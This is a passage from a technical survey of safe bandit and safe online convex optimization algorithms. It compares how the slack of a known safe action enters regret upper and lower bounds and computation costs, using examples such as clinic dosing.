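which is smallest when N is about T^(2/3). Both terms are then of order T^(2/3). For a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000.

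g is zero whenever the constraint affects which action is best. Even when the faster rate applies, the learner needs to know roughly how large g is to stop exploring at the right time.

OPLB and LC-LUCB have regret of order √T in both cases, but they solve a slightly easier problem than the one Amani and colleagues study, where the learner has to infer the cost xᵀBθ of an action x from the losses it observes, using the known matrix B. The learner's uncertainty about this cost is the confidence width of Bᵀx, and playing x may do little to reduce it if Bᵀx points in a different direction from x. The elliptical potential lemma bounds only the widths of the actions played, so it does not help here. Random exploration reduces the uncertainty in every direction, including that of Bᵀx. Pacchiano and colleagues say that their √T rate does not immediately extend to this model, except in special cases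 such as convex action sets with B equal to the identity matrix.

### Proposing first and scaling back afterwards

OPLB and LC-LUCB need stretched error bars because the best action may be missing from the pessimistic set. Gangrade and Saligrama describe a method from Hutchinson and colleagues (2024) that avoids this problem by letting the learner propose an action that may be unsafe. The learner chooses the proposal with DOSS, an algorithm for soft constraints that selects the action with the highest optimistic reward among all actions that might be safe. This larger set contains the best action with high probability, so ordinary error bars are enough for optimism. The learner then scales the proposal back towards x₀ until it passes the pessimistic test, and plays the result.

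This is the adaptive mixing described earlier, and its regret is of order (1 + Δ₀/s)·d√T. Unlike LC-LUCB, it does not require r₀ to be known, and its bound contains Δ₀ instead of 1 − r₀.

The drawback is that finding the best proposal among the actions that might be safe is NP-hard. The set of these actions is generally not convex, because it extends far in directions the learner has rarely tried. A standard simplification replaces the confidence ellipsoid with a shape that has flat sides. For DOSS with m constraints in d dimensions, this requires solving (2d)^(m+1) optimization problems in every round, or 160,000 with ten dimensions and three constraints.

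LC-LUCB has a related difficulty on general convex action sets. Its pessimistic set is convex, but so is the optimistic reward, and maximizing a convex function over a convex set can be very hard. The same simplification is practical here because it requires solving only 2d problems per round, but it increases the regret bound by a factor of √d.

### Random noise in place of error bars

Thompson sampling is another way to simplify the computation. The learner adds random noise to its estimate of θ and plays the action that looks best under the noisy estimate. The noise is larger in directions the learner has explored less, so it sometimes tries actions it knows little about. The reward is linear in the action for a single noisy estimate, which makes the maximization much easier.

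Moradipari and colleagues introduced Safe-LTS, a version for hard constraints, in 2019. It samples only the reward vector and keeps the usual pessimistic safe set. The test for membership in that set contains the norm ‖x‖, so the learner must solve a second-order cone program, a convex problem that standard software can handle but that takes more computation than a linear program. Gangrade and Saligrama point out that the matrix inside the norm also becomes more ill-conditioned as data accumulate, which slows the solver further.

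The S-COLTS algorithm adds noise to the cost estimates as well as the reward estimates. The learner treats the noisy costs as correct and proposes, among the actions that meet the noisy constraints, the one with the highest noisy reward. These constraints are linear, so this step is a linear program if the action set is a polytope. The proposal may be unsafe, so the learner scales it back towards x₀, as Hutchinson's method does. The scaling step still uses the full error bars, but it involves only one variable.

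S-COLTS draws a single random vector, scales it to the current uncertainty, then adds it to the reward estimate and subtracts it from each of the m constraint estimates. Noise that makes the best action look more rewarding therefore also makes it look safer. In a constant fraction of rounds, the best action appears both safe and at least as good as it really is, and the regret bounds depend on m only logarithmically. The more obvious design draws separate noise for the reward and for each constraint, but then in many rounds at least one constraint is likely to receive noise that makes the good actions look unsafe. In Gangrade and Saligrama's simple experiments, this design produced useful proposals less often as m grew, and existing analyses of it give bounds that grow exponentially in m.

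The regret proof must also cover rounds with unhelpful noise. A round is useful if the proposed action's shortfall is no larger than its confidence width, because the learner then either does well or tries something it knows little about. Gangrade and Saligrama compare every round with the most recent useful one and show that the loss in a round is at most 8(1 + Δ₀/s) times a combination of the widths in the two rounds. Useful rounds are frequent enough that none is compared with many others, so total regret still grows like √T.

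The next table follows Gangrade and Saligrama's comparison and leaves out logarithmic factors in the regret. The log t in the last column appears because later rounds require more precision.

| Method | Slack factor | Rest of the regret bound | Computation in round t |
|---|---|---|---|
| LC-LUCB and similar optimistic methods | 1 + Δ₀/s | d√T | NP-hard in general |
| The same methods, simplified | 1 + Δ₀/s | d^(3/2)·√T | d × cone program × log t |
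| Safe-LTS | 1 + Δ₀/s | d^(3/2)·√T | cone program × log t |
| S-COLTS | 1 + Δ₀/s | d^(3/2)·√T | linear program × log t |

The extra factor of √d for the sampling methods comes from the size of the noise. The learner does not know which direction matters, so the noise has to be large enough in all of them. A random vector with entries of size about 1 in all d directions has length about √d, and the proof has to allow for that full length.

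The entries for the slack factor slightly favor the older methods. The published theorem for LC-LUCB has 1 − r₀ in place of Δ₀, and Pacchiano and colleagues give the slack factor of Safe-LTS as 1/τ. The difference for Safe-LTS is mostly notation, since the slack at the origin is τ and the ratio reduces to 1/τ if the reward gap is bounded by a constant.

All four rows have the same slack factor, so choosing S-COLTS does not improve the guarantee when the starting action is close to the limit. S-COLTS can greatly reduce computation, but its regret bound is larger by a factor of √d.

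The extra √d may also affect regret in practice. Pacchiano and colleagues compared LC-LUCB with Safe-LTS, starting both from the origin, in problems with 3, 5 and 10 dimensions at thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. LC-LUCB had lower regret in every case. The action sets consisted of a few line segments, on which LC-LUCB is easy to run, so the comparison does not show how a simplified version would do on a general convex set.

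Learning was again harder at lower thresholds. In the ten-dimensional problem, however, the best action has a cost of about 0.42, so it is safe at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.8. At 0.2, the learner can use only part of it. As the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the gap-to-slack ratio rises only from 2 to about 2.4, while the prescribed stretching factor of LC-LUCB rises from 5 to 11. An algorithm that responds to the ratio might therefore lose less from the lower threshold than LC-LUCB does.

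### When the learner does not know the slack

Safe-LTS does not have to estimate the slack, because it starts from the origin, where the slack is τ. In other problems, the learner may first have to estimate the slack by repeating x₀, which adds Δ₀ to the regret each time.

In the 2020 version of OPLB, the learner plays x₀ until its average observed cost plus three error bars is at most τ, where the error bar after t rounds is √(2·log(1/δ)/t). Pacchiano and colleagues show that, with high probability, this phase lasts between 8·log(1/δ)/s² and 32·log(1/δ)/s² rounds. The bounds scale as 1/s² because the error bar has to shrink to a fraction of the slack s, and halving an error bar takes four times as much data. The length of the phase then gives an estimate of the slack that lies between s/2 and s. Using this estimate in the stretching factor makes the factor at most twice as large as with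 the true slack.

The constants can make the first phase long. Pacchiano and colleagues set δ = 1/T². For the clinic, with a million patients, noise of scale 1 and a slack of 0.1, the first phase lasts between about 22,000 and 88,000 patients. With a slack of 0.02, it lasts at least 550,000 patients and could outlast the trial.

Gangrade and Saligrama use a different stopping rule, which does not depend on T. The learner keeps an upper and a lower bound on the slack and stops once the lower bound is at least half the upper bound. At a failure probability of 1%, this takes about 25,000 patients for a slack of 0.1 and about 650,000 for a slack of 0.02. The learner later returns to x₀ (see the previous section) at most about d²/s² times, up to logarithmic factors.

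The initial phase matters little in a long enough run. Its loss is of order Δ₀/s², while the main term of the regret bound is of order (Δ₀/s)·d√T, which is larger once √T exceeds 1/(ds). The bound improves on always playing x₀ only once √T exceeds about d/s, and by then the loss from estimating the slack is no longer the larger of the two terms, up to constants and logarithms. For the clinic with a slack of 0.1, 25,000 patients on the standard regimen lose about 10,000 units of relief in total. The main term for a million patients is about the same, ignoring constants and logarithms.

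The journal version of OPLB and LC-LUCB must also estimate 1 − r₀, which can take longer than estimating the slack s. The first phase lasts up to 32·log(2T/δ) times the larger of 1/s² and 1/(1 − r₀)². If the safe action's reward r₀ is 0.99 out of a possible 1, then 1/(1 − r₀)² is 10,000, although the learner could gain at most 0.01 per round by finding a better action. S-COLTS avoids this step because neither its noise nor its scaling depends on r₀.

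Past data can shorten or replace the first phase. If the clinic has reliable records of 25,000 earlier patients on the standard regimen, observed with the same noise, it already has the estimate that S-COLTS would otherwise obtain in that phase.

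## How much of the growth is unavoidable

The factor 1 + Δ₀/s comes from bounds on particular algorithms, so a better algorithm or a tighter proof might remove it. A lower bound can rule this out by showing that every algorithm has at least a certain regret on some problem. The usual proof constructs two problems that look almost the same to the learner but require different behavior.

Pacchiano and colleagues proved such a bound in 2020 for K separate arms under the averaged constraint. With at least four arms and noise of scale 1, no algorithm that respects the constraint can guarantee regret below

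max(√((K − 1)T)/27, 1/(6s²)).

The first term is a standard lower bound for bandits without constraints, and the second is the regret caused by a small slack. The theorem assumes average rewards between 0 and 1, but two of the arms in its proof have average rewards of 4 and 2.

The 2024 journal version rescales the rewards, which changes the bound to

max(√((K − 1)T)/27, (1 − r₀)/(21s²)).

For linear bandits, Pacchiano and colleagues replace the first term with d√T/(8e²) and keep the second. The rescaled rewards stay between 0 and 1 only if the safe arm's reward r₀ is at least 1/8. At r₀ = 1/8, the slack term is 1/(24s²), a quarter of the 2020 value.

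### Where the 1/s² comes from

The proof uses two problems that differ only in the cost of one arm. With r₀ = 1/8, a threshold of 0.5 and a slack of 0.1, the first four arms are as follows.

| Arm | Average reward | Average cost if arm 4 is unsafe | Average cost if arm 4 is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (known safe) | 0.125 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

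If arm 4 is unsafe, the best policy plays arm 1 two thirds of the time and arm 2 one third of the time, which gives an average reward of about 0.42. If arm 4 is safe, it can replace arm 1, and the average reward rises to about 0.67.

A learner that plays arm 1 less than half the time loses at least 0.02 per round when arm 4 is unsafe. One that plays arm 1 at least half the time loses at least about 0.19 per round when arm 4 is safe. To do well on both problems, the learner has to find out whether arm 4 is safe, which it can do only by playing it.

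The two possible costs of arm 4 are 3s apart and the noise has scale 1, so the learner needs at least about 1/(9s²) plays to tell them apart. If arm 4 is unsafe, each of these plays loses 0.5, because arm 2 uses the same amount of the limit and earns 0.5 more. The total loss is therefore at least about 1/(18s²), or 5.6 for a slack of 0.1. The theorem's lower bound is slightly smaller, about 4.2.

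The published proof derives its constant differently, using 2s² for the information in one play of arm 4. The correct value is 4.5s², so the proof overstates the number of plays. But it also understates the loss per play, using 1/6 instead of 1/2. The stated bound still holds when both numbers are corrected.

### When the slack term matters

The slack term exceeds the ordinary √T term only for a limited range of T. With four arms and a slack of 0.1, the 2020 statement gives a range from about 1,090 rounds, where the theorem starts to apply, to 67,500. The corrected version with r₀ = 1/8 gives a range from about 2,175 to 4,219 rounds. In that version, the slack term is never larger if the slack is above about 0.14. With a slack of 0.02, it is larger from about 54,000 rounds to about 2.6 million.

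The lower bound adds 1/s² only at the start, so in longer runs it matches the bound for a bandit without a safety constraint. The upper bound for OPB, the algorithm for separate arms, instead multiplies √T by a factor of order 1/s however long the run is.

Pacchiano and colleagues show that even the additive term makes regret grow faster in constrained learning than in unconstrained learning if the slack is small relative to T. For example, if 1/s equals √d·T^(3/8) and r₀ is at most 1/2, regret must grow like d·T^(3/4), compared with d√T for an unconstrained learner. They leave open whether the square in 1/s² is optimal.

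A much larger lower bound than this would have to grow with T. The theorem applies once T reaches about 22/s², and because rewards lie between 0 and 1, no learner's regret can exceed about 22/s² by then.

### A lower bound that multiplies √T

A different pair of problems gives a bound of order √T/s. The argument is this report's own derivation from standard tools.

Suppose there are two arms and the learner knows everything except the second arm's cost. The safe arm has reward 0 and cost τ − s. The second arm has reward 1, and its cost is either τ + s (the low-cost case) or τ + s + ε (the high-cost case), where ε = 1/√T. The learner observes costs with normally distributed noise of variance 1, and the constraint applies to the average cost of its policy in each round.

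If the learner plays the second arm with probability p, the average cost in the low-cost case is τ − s + 2sp. The largest safe p is therefore 1/2, and the best policy earns 1/2 per round. In the high-cost case, the largest safe p is only s/(2s + ε). A learner that cannot tell the cases apart has to stay at or below this lower cap. In the low-cost case, it then loses at least

1/2 − s/(2s + ε) = ε/(2(2s + ε))

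in every round. With s = 0.1 and T = 10,000, ε is 0.01 and the cap is about 0.476. The loss is about 0.024 per round, or 238 in total.

It remains to show that the learner often stays under the cap in the low-cost case. The hard guarantee says that in the high-cost case it does so in every round with probability at least 1 − δ. Pinsker's inequality limits how much this probability can differ between the two cases. The difference is at most √(D/2), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how well the data distinguish the cases. Each play of the second arm adds ε²/2 to D, and a play of the safe arm adds nothing. There are at most T plays, so

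D ≤ Tε²/2 = 1/2,

and the probabilities differ by at most 1/2. With probability at least 1/2 − δ, the learner therefore stays under the cap in the low-cost case too, and its regret is at least

Tε/(2(2s + ε)) = √T/(4s + 2ε) ≥ √T/(6s).

The last step requires s ≥ ε, which means T ≥ 1/s². In shorter runs, the same formula gives a loss of more than 1/6 per round, so regret is proportional to T.

With δ = 0.01, the probability in the example is at least 0.49, and the expected regret is at least about 117 if unsafe rounds cannot count as negative regret. These lower bounds are conservative because a safe learner plays the second arm in at most about half the rounds. Including this limit raises the bound on the probability to about 0.64 and the bound on expected regret to about 150.

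The reward gap Δ₀ in the low-cost case is 1/2. If the second arm's reward is r instead of 1, the gap and the regret both scale by r, so we can write the bound as (Δ₀/s)·√T/3, which has the same gap-to-slack ratio as the upper bounds.

The argument also works for a linear bandit with a constraint on each action. The learner chooses a point on the segment between the two actions instead of a probability, and the cap is the same. An action that gives the second endpoint a weight of at most 1/2 shifts the observed cost by at most ε/2, so each round provides at most a quarter as much information as playing the second endpoint itself. The probability of staying under the cap in the low-cost case rises to nearly 3/4.

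The next table compares this argument with the journal version's bound for four arms and r₀ = 1/8. The last column gives the regret in the low-cost case if the learner stays under the cap.

| Slack s | Rounds T | Journal lower bound | Regret under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 6.4 | 238 |
| 0.1 | 1,000,000 | 64 | 2,488 |
| 0.02 | 10,000 | does not apply | 1,000 |
| 0.02 | 1,000,000 | 104 | 12,195 |

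### Why more information does not help

The limit on D holds even if the learner plays the second arm in every round, so the bound would be the same if the learner received a measurement of that arm's cost each round, whichever arm it played. The learner loses reward because it has to stay short of a boundary that it knows only to within about 1/√T. Diluted exploration can slow the learner down further, but it doesn't cause this loss.

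Regret can grow as √T even on a problem that is easy in the ordinary sense. The low-cost case is the same problem for every T, and only the alternative that the learner must guard against changes with T. A learner with a hard guarantee therefore has regret of order √T/s on this problem for every T above 1/s². Without the constraint, a learner would quickly discover that an arm with reward 1 is better than an arm with reward 0, and its regret would grow only logarithmically.

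Allowing violations can avoid some of this regret. Chen and colleagues (2022), cited by Pacchiano and colleagues, use a soft constraint and obtain regret of order (log T)² on a fixed problem. In the two-arm example, a learner could play the second arm half the time in both cases. It would have no regret in the low-cost case, and in the high-cost case it would exceed the limit by 0.005 per round, or 50 over 10,000 rounds. A learner that rules out this violation may give up 238 units of reward.

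### How much data a safe policy requires

Published bounds for a related problem depend on slack in the same way. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) studies constrained Markov decision processes, in which each action also changes the state of a system and so affects later rewards and costs. The system has S states and A actions, and a reward k steps in the future counts γᵏ times as much as one now, for some γ below 1.

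The learner in this model has a simulator, so it can try any action in any state without risk. At the end, it must return a policy whose total reward is within η of the best possible. Vaswani and colleagues compare two requirements for that policy. Under *relaxed feasibility*, it may violate the constraint by up to η, and the learner needs about

SA/((1 − γ)³η²)

samples, ignoring logarithms. This is the same as without a constraint. Under *strict feasibility*, the policy must satisfy the constraint exactly, and the number of samples rises to about

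SA/((1 − γ)⁵η²ζ²),

where ζ is the Slater constant, the largest slack of any policy. Vaswani and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound for strict feasibility, so the factor of 1/ζ² is unavoidable.

Total reward and slack can be as large as 1/(1 − γ) in this model, so (1 − γ)ζ is the slack as a fraction of its largest possible value. Requiring strict feasibility multiplies the number of samples needed by 1/((1 − γ)ζ)². With γ = 0.9 and ζ = 1, the fraction is 0.1 and the learner needs about 100 times as many samples.

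The extra samples come from a safety margin. The learner solves an estimated version of the problem with a slightly tighter constraint, so that errors in the estimate don't make the final policy unsafe. Tightening the constraint lowers the reward, and the Lagrange multiplier is the reward lost per unit of tightening. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) bounds the multiplier by a constant divided by (1 − γ)ζ. In the low-cost case of the two-arm example, the multiplier is 1/(2s), so a margin of 0.005 with a slack of 0.1 lowers the reward by 0.025 per round.

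Keeping the loss of reward below η requires a margin proportional to ηζ. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) sets it to ηζ/32 in a model of long-run average reward. The error in the estimates must then be about as small as the margin, so the number of samples grows like 1/(η²ζ²). The upper bound for the average-reward model has the same factor.

A regret bound implies a sample bound of this form. Suppose a bandit learner uses a safe policy in each of T rounds and has total regret R. The average of these policies is also safe, and its reward is R/T below that of the best safe policy. If R is about √T/s, reducing this shortfall to η takes about 1/(s²η²) rounds. With slack s = 0.1 and η = 0.01, this is about a million rounds, compared with about 10,000 if the regret were √T.

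*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) uses a conversion of this kind for learners without a simulator, which act in episodes of H steps. It obtains about SAH³/η² samples for relaxed feasibility and SAH⁵/(η²ζ²) for strict feasibility. The lower bound for strict feasibility carries over from the simulator setting, because a learner with a simulator could imitate any online algorithm using the same number of samples.

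### Many arms, and actions with more slack

The two-arm argument doesn't show how regret depends on the number of arms, K. Combining it with the standard lower bound for unconstrained bandits gives a lower bound of order max(√(KT), √T/s), where s is the slack. OPB's upper bound is of order √(KT)/s when the safe arm's reward is low. With 100 arms and a slack of 0.1, the lower bound is about 10√T and the upper bound is about 100√T, ignoring constants.

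The strict-feasibility lower bound contains the product SA/ζ², which suggests that the larger expression may be correct. But Vaswani and colleagues prove this bound with more complex constructions than those for unconstrained decision processes, and it does not directly settle the case of a bandit, which has only one state.

The bandit lower bounds also don't show whether regret must depend on the known safe arm's slack s or on the Slater constant ζ. The two are equal in both constructions, because no arm has more slack than the known safe arm. In the simulator results, the number of samples depends on ζ, even if the learner initially knows only a policy with less slack. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* points out that the learner can replace ζ with any known positive lower bound on it, such as the slack of a known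 safe policy, but the sample bound is then correspondingly larger. Vaswani and colleagues show that a learner with a simulator can also estimate ζ to within a factor of two, using about SA/((1 − γ)³ζ²) additional samples.

The clinic from the earlier examples knows by linearity that one unit of medicine A has a slack of 0.3, compared with 0.1 for the standard regimen. One unit gives a relief score of only 0.15, so the reward gap rises from 0.4 to 0.55, but the gap-to-slack ratio falls from 4 to about 1.8. The clinic therefore gets a better guarantee by using one unit of A as its known safe action, even though the standard regimen is a better treatment.

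When the costs of the other actions are unknown, the learner first has to use its original slack to find a safe action with more slack. It could then mix with that action for the rest of the run. A small initial slack might then cause only a temporary loss, and the long-run regret might depend on the larger slack instead. The lower bounds above do not rule this out.

### Saving slack for later

A hard constraint applies separately in every round, so the learner loses any slack it doesn't use. *Conservative Bandits* (2016), by Wu and colleagues, instead constrains the learner's total reward, so unused slack carries over to later rounds. The learner has a default arm with average reward μ₀. After every round t, the learner's total reward must be at least (1 − α)μ₀t, where α is the fraction of the default reward that it may give up.

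Each play of the default arm yields αμ₀ more reward than the minimum, and this surplus accumulates. If μ₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the minimum rises by 0.45 per round. Nine plays of the default arm yield 4.5 on average, which equals the minimum after ten rounds, so the learner can use the tenth round to try an arm that might give no reward. If the constraint applied to each action separately and the arms were unrelated, the learner could never try such an arm.

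Papers differ on which total has to stay above the minimum. Wu and colleagues require the total expected reward to stay above it with high probability, while *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the requirement to the rewards the learner actually receives. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the idea to linear rewards, including the case where the learner has to estimate the default policy's reward.

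The lower bound in *Conservative Bandits* is

max(K/((16e + 8)αμ₀), √(KT)/√(16e + 8)),

provided that T is large enough relative to K and 1/α. The first term is about K/(51αμ₀) and the second about √(KT)/7. For four arms and the numbers above, the first term is only about 1.6, while the second reaches 28 after 10,000 rounds. The slack αμ₀ does not multiply √T. The proof uses only the requirement on total reward after the last round, so the same bound applies to a learner that may fall below the minimum earlier and catch up by the end.

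Being able to save slack does not fully explain why the amount of slack matters so much less here. The two-arm argument above bounds only the average probability of playing the second arm, so it still works if the learner may exceed the cost limit in some rounds, as long as its total expected cost after T rounds is at most τT. A learner that saves slack under this rule still has regret of order √T/s in the low-cost case, because the best policy uses the entire limit and leaves no surplus to cover the uncertainty about costs.

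In a conservative bandit, the constraint is on the reward itself, so the best arm satisfies it by a margin. Once the learner plays good arms most of the time, its surplus over the required reward grows in proportion to T, while the reward it loses to exploration grows only like √T. Eventually the surplus covers all further exploration, and the constraint no longer affects the learner.

The two-arm bound, which applies when the learner cannot save slack, relies on a best policy that lies exactly on the limit. If the best action has some slack, the learner can eventually certify it and play it without mixing, as Amani and colleagues' algorithm does in its faster case. The two-arm argument then does not show that the starting action's slack must keep multiplying √T.

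## Slack in safe online convex optimization

A bandit learner can learn which actions earn the most because the reward vector θ never changes. In safe online convex optimization, an adversary picks a new loss function every round, and only the constraint stays fixed. Chaudhary and Kalathil simulate an operator who spreads computing work over five sites in New York State. Electricity prices change every hour, so a cheap site can become expensive, but the unknown load limits stay the same.

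The reward gap Δ₀ has no fixed counterpart in safe online convex optimization, because the known safe action may be almost the best choice in one round and much worse than the best in the next. The guarantees therefore use a worst-case bound on the difference in loss. If every action has length at most L and moving an action by one unit changes its loss by at most G, the losses of two actions differ by at most 2LG in any round. A multiple of LG/s then replaces the ratio Δ₀/s, where s is the slack of the known safe action.

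In the bandit problem, Amani and colleagues obtain regret of order √T if the learner knows how much slack the best action has. Chaudhary and Kalathil point out that this assumption makes little sense when an adversary can change the losses arbitrarily, because the best action in hindsight depends on losses the adversary hasn't chosen yet.

### Exploring around the baseline

Chaudhary and Kalathil's algorithm, SO-PGD (safe online projected gradient descent), explores for T₀ rounds, estimates the constraint once, and then minimizes losses with a standard optimization method on the resulting pessimistic safe set.

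During exploration, the learner plays

xₜ = (1 − ρ)x₀ + ρζₜ,

where x₀ is the known safe action and ζₜ is a random vector of length at most 1, with mean zero and variance σ² in every direction. If the constraint vector has length at most S, then ζₜ costs at most S. Chaudhary and Kalathil set ρ = s/S, so the random part adds at most s to the cost. This keeps every exploratory action safe, provided that the cost of x₀ is not negative. With S = 1 and a slack of 0.2, the random part has length at most 0.2. With a slack of 0.02, it has length at most 0.02.

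The method requires that small steps from x₀ in every direction stay feasible. The clinic's standard regimen contains no medicine B, so a random step from it would sometimes give a negative dose of B.

The random part is what reveals the cost of unfamiliar directions, and its contribution to the data matrix is proportional to ρ². After T₀ rounds, with high probability, the confidence width of any action is at most

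w = √2·βLS/(σs√T₀),

where β is the radius of the confidence ellipsoid.

In the remaining rounds, the learner moves its action a short distance in the direction that would have reduced the latest loss fastest. If the result lies outside the pessimistic set, the learner plays the nearest point in the set.

The regret has three parts. Exploration loses at most 2LG per round, and the gradient steps add at most 2LG√T compared with a fixed action in the pessimistic set. The third part arises because the pessimistic set usually leaves out the best safe action. An action is certain to pass the pessimistic test if its true cost is at least 2w below the threshold. Chaudhary and Kalathil therefore tighten every constraint by 2w and bound the distance from the best safe action to the smaller set by 2w√d/C. Here C is a positive constant that depends only on the constraint vectors and thresholds. The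 total is at most

2LG·T₀ + 2LG√T + (√(8d)·LGSβ/(Cσs))·T/√T₀.

They choose T₀ = T^(2/3), which makes the first and last terms of order T^(2/3). The slack enters the last term as 1/s.

### Is 1/s the right power?

The power of s in the bound depends partly on the constant C, for which Chaudhary and Kalathil give no formula. Where two constraints meet at a sharp corner, tightening both by a small amount can move the corner a long way, and C has to account for this. If x₀ moves towards the boundary of a fixed safe set, C stays the same and the bound grows like 1/s.

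A regret bound without C is also possible. Mixing the best safe action with x₀, with a weight of 2w/s on x₀, lowers its cost by 2w and moves it by at most 4Lw/s. Because w already contains a factor of 1/s, this regret bound grows like T^(2/3)/s².

SO-PGD explores for T^(2/3) rounds whatever the slack s, although s is known. A learner with a small slack would do better to explore for longer. Setting the exploration length T₀ proportional to (T/s)^(2/3) balances the first and last terms of the bound, and both then grow like (T/s)^(2/3). A tenfold cut in slack would then multiply the bound by about 4.6 instead of 10.

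The slack has a much larger effect on the number of rounds needed for any guarantee. The proof requires x₀ to remain inside the tightened safe set, so 2w must be at most s. Since w is proportional to 1/(s√T₀), the number of exploration rounds must be at least proportional to 1/s⁴. With T₀ = T^(2/3), the total number of rounds must be at least proportional to 1/s⁶, so halving the slack multiplies the minimum number of rounds by 64.

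Chaudhary and Kalathil do not test these powers in their main experiments. They draw the baseline at random from the safe set and do not report how regret changes with its slack. The experiments use a square safe set in two dimensions, a million rounds, and 10,000 rounds of exploration. Regret divided by t^(2/3) settles at about 20 for linear losses and about 4 for quadratic ones, which fits the predicted growth over time.

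### Scaling back an optimistic proposal

OSOCO (optimistically safe online convex optimization), an algorithm by Hutchinson and colleagues, does not need a separate exploration phase. It adapts a method from safe bandits that proposes an action and then scales it back, and its regret is of order √T.

In each round, an ordinary online learning method proposes an action x̃ₜ from the optimistic set, and OSOCO plays ρₜx̃ₜ, where ρₜ is the largest safe scaling factor. OSOCO then passes the loss function to the online learning method, which can compute the loss of x̃ₜ even though OSOCO never played it.

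OSOCO could instead play the point in the pessimistic set nearest to the proposal, as SO-PGD does after a gradient step. Hutchinson and colleagues prefer scaling because it preserves the proposal's direction, so the learner can infer more from the observed cost about whether it could have played the full proposal.

OSOCO's optimistic set changes as data arrive, so the algorithm works in phases and updates its sets only when the determinant of the data matrix has doubled. There are only d log T phases, up to a constant factor, so restarting the online learning method in each one adds little regret.

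The optimistic set is also generally not convex, which rules out plain gradient descent. Hutchinson and colleagues suggest methods such as Hedge, which picks actions at random and favours those that would have done well so far. Hedge gives total regret of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors, but is slow to compute. A faster version enlarges the optimistic set slightly so that it splits into 2d convex pieces, then runs gradient descent in each piece and uses Hedge to choose among them. This takes 2d projections per round and raises the regret bound to order d^(3/2)·√T.

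### Where the slack enters OSOCO's bound

OSOCO assumes that the origin is an available action and that every threshold is strictly positive. The origin has zero cost, so its slack s is the smallest threshold. If the known safe action is elsewhere, the learner can shift the coordinates to put it at the origin, but this requires knowing that action's cost exactly. The shift leaves the slack unchanged and at most doubles the bound on the size of the action set.

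With probability at least 1 − 2δ, no round violates the constraint and the regret is at most

(8LG/s)·β√(3dT log T) + C_A√(4dT log T) + 4LG√(2T log(1/δ)),

where C_A measures the performance of the online learning method. Only the first term contains the slack. Hutchinson and colleagues call it the "cost of safety", because it bounds the extra loss from playing the scaled actions instead of the proposals. The other two terms bound the regret the proposals would have had.

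The first term follows from the mixing argument for bandits. Scaling a proposal by ρₜ moves it by at most (1 − ρₜ)L, which adds at most (1 − ρₜ)LG to the loss.

This can overstate the loss when the baseline is a good action. By convexity, scaling adds at most

(1 − ρₜ)(fₜ(0) − fₜ(x̃ₜ)),

which is small in any round where the proposal hardly improves on the origin. In the earlier single-dose example, for instance, a tighter limit also reduces what is at stake. The published bound uses the worst case LG instead, where L covers unsafe doses as well, so it grows as s falls.

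In the worst case, though, no algorithm can avoid the factor of 1/s. The adversary can repeat one linear loss in every round, which recreates the two-action problem from the previous section. The learner in that problem knew all the rewards and still had regret of order √T/s, so seeing the loss functions does not help. For a fixed dimension, OSOCO's bound has the best possible dependence on s and T, up to constants and logarithms.

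Hutchinson and colleagues also analyze a weaker requirement, under which the expected cost must stay within the threshold in every round. In this case, OSOCO tightens each threshold by s/T to allow for the small chance that its confidence sets are wrong, which adds only a constant to the total regret. The same variant handles constraints that vary randomly around a fixed average, provided the learner knows the average slack of its starting action.

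In simulations averaged over 30 trials, an earlier algorithm that allows violations had the lowest regret but violated the constraint substantially. OSOCO had the next lowest regret, lower than SO-PGD's, and never violated the fixed constraint.

### Both bounds at the same T

This numerical comparison uses a two-dimensional problem with one constraint and a baseline at the origin. L, G, S and the noise scale all equal 1, and δ is 0.01. SO-PGD explores with vectors drawn uniformly from the unit circle, so σ² = 1/2. The regularization constant λ is 1 for SO-PGD and 4 in OSOCO's theorem. The run lasts ten billion rounds because the constants make the bounds meaningless in much shorter runs.

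The table gives only the terms that contain the slack, and sets SO-PGD's unspecified constant C to 1.

| Slack s | SO-PGD bound | Rounds before SO-PGD's guarantee applies | OSOCO bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.1 billion | 520 million | 0.44 billion |
| 0.02 | 11 billion (guarantee does not apply) | 950 trillion | 4.4 billion |

Always playing the baseline would incur a regret of at most ten billion. With a slack of 0.2, OSOCO and SO-PGD both guarantee much less regret. With a slack of 0.02, OSOCO still guarantees a regret of less than five billion, but SO-PGD has no guarantee.

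Both bounds grow tenfold between the rows, so OSOCO does not reduce the effect of a small slack on the main term. However, its bound grows more slowly with T and does not require a minimum number of rounds that grows like 1/s⁶. Its slack term falls below the baseline's maximum loss after about 11 million rounds with the larger slack and 1.7 billion with the smaller one.

OSOCO's advantage at ten billion rounds is partly due to the fixed length of SO-PGD's exploration phase, which is T^(2/3), or 4.6 million, rounds. With a slack of 0.2, exploring for about 71 million rounds instead would lower SO-PGD's bound to about 0.43 billion, almost the same as OSOCO's. OSOCO's bound would then be lower only in longer runs.

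### A measure of difficulty for general constraints

Scaling back works for linear constraints, but other problems may need a different way to make a promising action safe. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* covers general action sets and general classes of constraint functions. Like OSOCO, its algorithm takes proposals from an optimistic set, but it does not specify the rule, or *mapping*, that converts them into actions in the pessimistic set. OSOCO's scaling step is one such mapping.

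The paper measures the quality of a mapping by a number κ*, the largest possible value of

(loss of the safe action − loss of the proposal) / (width of the safe action).

The width is the largest difference between the values that constraint functions consistent with the data assign to the action. If the mapping is random, the ratio uses expected values. A small κ* means that whenever safety forces the learner to accept a much worse action, that action's constraint value is uncertain, so the learner gains information by playing it.

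The regret is at most κ* times the sum of the widths, plus the regret of the proposals and a term of order √T. The sum of the widths depends on how quickly the learner can estimate the constraint function and on the eluder dimension, which measures how long a sequence of actions can keep revealing new information about that function. For linear constraints, the sum is of order d√T up to logarithmic factors.

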